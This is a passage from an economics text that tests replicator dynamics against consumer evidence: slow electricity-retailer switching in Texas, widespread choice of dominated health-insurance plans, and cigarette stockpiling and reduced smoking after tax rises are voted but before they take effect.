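Records of household contracts show how rarely people reconsider when the results are hard to see. In January 2002, Texas let households choose their electricity retailer, initially assigning everyone to the old utility's retail company. Every retailer supplied the same power over the same wires. Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017), in *Power to Choose?*, studied one former utility's area, where several new retailers were consistently cheaper. Switching took about 15 minutes on a public website and saved an average of about $100, or 8%, in the first year. More than four years after the market opened, the old company still had over 60% of sales.

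"Power to Choose?", a study of the Texas residential electricity market, estimates that the incumbent company's customers looked at other offers in about 2% of months. If everyone who looked had left, about 38% of the customers would have remained after four years. The company kept more than that because many who looked still preferred it, perhaps because they mistakenly believed its power was more reliable. Customers valued its name at about $60 a month in the early years and at less than $15 by the fifth year.

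Consumers in the replicator model can also be slow to switch, but for a different reason. Hummel and McAfee's monopolist could overcharge because its customers rarely met anyone who had made the opposite choice. In Texas the new retailers had nearly 40% of sales by 2006, and at that share the factor x(1 − x) is close to its maximum. A shortage of people to copy therefore cannot explain why so many households stayed with the incumbents. Households that did look for another retailer could compare every offer on the website, including offers that nobody they knew had taken.

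Households mostly looked at other offers in the month after a large bill, which in Texas is often in summer. This resembles the dissatisfaction rule, in which people reconsider when their own payoff is low. Hortaçsu and colleagues found no evidence that households looked ahead, for example by comparing prices in spring before turning on the air conditioning. Households lost money by not looking ahead, but also by not paying attention, since cheaper offers were available in almost every month.

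Other studies of electricity contracts also suggest that knowing about a better offer is not enough to make people switch. Dressler's *Switching Costs and Limited Awareness in Retail Electricity Markets* found that limited awareness and switching costs both kept Belgian households from efficient choices. *From Intent to Inertia* links a survey experiment with 3% of Denmark's working-age population to smart-meter data, and finds a very large gap between people's intention to switch and what they did.

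Health insurance gives a stricter test, because some plans are worse than others for everybody. Suppose two plans differ only in price and in the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer does. One costs $1,600 a year with a $500 deductible, and the other costs $900 with a $1,000 deductible. The first costs $700 more and can save at most $500, so it is strictly dominated. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examines the choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm where nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated in this way. Most employees chose a dominated plan. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) estimates that the high-deductible plan dominates at roughly half of firms, and that choosing it typically saves over $500 a year.

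The popularity of these plans is consistent with the theorem that strictly dominated strategies die out, because the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. But their popularity shows that the process can be too slow to matter. An employee chooses a plan about once a year and sees only what she paid under her own. Seeing a colleague's medical bills would not help her much, since they depend mainly on the colleague's health.

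### Acting before a tax rises

Suppose a legislature votes to raise the cigarette tax three months from now. Until then a pack costs the same and gives the same pleasure, so the payoff from smoking does not change. The replicator equation therefore predicts the same behavior during those months as it would have without the vote, as does any rule that responds only to present payoffs, including best response. A myopic smoker would not stock up either, because a pack she will smoke next month costs money now but gives her no pleasure yet.

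Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), used the delay between the vote for a cigarette tax rise and the date it took effect. They collected the dates of tax rises in American states and compared them with monthly cigarette sales and with the number of cigarettes mothers smoked each month, taken from birth records. They first checked whether shops raised prices early. In Alaska, which voted in May 1997 for a 70-cent rise from October, the price rose by only 4 cents in the third quarter and by 88 cents in the fourth.

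| Measure | Data | Average | Change after a vote for a $1 rise, before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs sold per person per month | 8,675 state-months, 1982–1996 | 9.01 | +2.31 |
| Cigarettes smoked per mother per day | 4,341 state-months, 1989–1996 | 1.92 | −0.34 |

These estimates imply that sales increase by about 6% and smoking falls by about 4.5% for a rise of 25 cents. When California's tax went from 10 to 35 cents in January 1989, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. The increase in sales and the fall in smoking both suggest foresight. Smokers buy cigarettes while they are cheap, and they may also cut down because a habit they keep now will cost more later. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that the fall in smoking rules out myopic models.

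Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, dispute this part of the evidence. Using the same kind of birth records from before and after 150 tax changes between 1989 and 2009, they found that tax rises come with more news about cigarettes, more money for anti-smoking programmes and more smoking bans. Without controls for these factors and for political donations by tobacco companies, they estimated that an announced rise of $1 lowered smoking by about 8% before it took effect. With the controls, the estimate fell to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. Smoking had also begun to decline well before most of the votes on the taxes. Rees-Jones and Rozema argue that anticipation is hard to separate from everything else that happens around a new tax, not that smokers fail to anticipate.

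This objection does not explain the stockpiling. Anti-smoking news and bans should reduce purchases, but purchases rose. Retailers may have bought some of the extra packs, since the sales figures record deliveries from wholesalers. However, in ten of the twelve largest recent tax changes that Gruber and Köszegi checked, the state taxed the stocks that shops already held, so shops had no reason to hoard. Stockpiling is therefore the stronger evidence that consumers act on a forecast.

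How far people look ahead may depend on how visible the change is. In *Cigarette Consumption and Tax Salience*, Cheng (2023) found that cigarette consumption falls before a rise in excise tax, the tax specific to cigarettes. When general sales tax rises, consumption falls only in the year after. Cheng attributes the difference to salience, or how noticeable a tax is to buyers. Rees-Jones and Rozema's work suggests another possible reason, which is that a rise in general sales tax is unlikely to come with an anti-smoking campaign.

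People who look ahead can also mispredict their own behavior. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked. Of those who expected not to be smoking five years later, only 31% had quit by then. A model that replaced myopia with accurate forecasts would therefore also misdescribe some consumers.

### Where the model fits consumers

The replicator equation suits consumers best when they choose often, lose little from a poor choice and can see how other people's choices turned out. The Swedish lottery met all these conditions. Choices of lunch places, mobile games and streamed music may nearly meet them if buyers can read reliable ratings.

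Replicator dynamics is a poor model of how people buy durable goods. Someone who buys a refrigerator every twelve years finds different models in the shop each time, so she cannot learn much about those now on sale from her own experience or her neighbour's. She also has to estimate years of electricity bills. Matzke and Wirth's model of habit and imitation allows for products that last, but its buyers do not make such estimates. Contracts pose a similar problem, as with the Texan households, because customers stay by default and in most months make no decision.

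When a change is announced in advance, consumers' present behaviour no longer follows from present payoffs. An analyst who fitted the replicator equation to Californian cigarette sales for December 1988 would infer that smoking had become more attractive, and would forecast further growth for the following month, when sales fell by about a third. Leaving out the months around the announcement would avoid that error, but it would also exclude consumers' response to the tax, which governments often want to predict.
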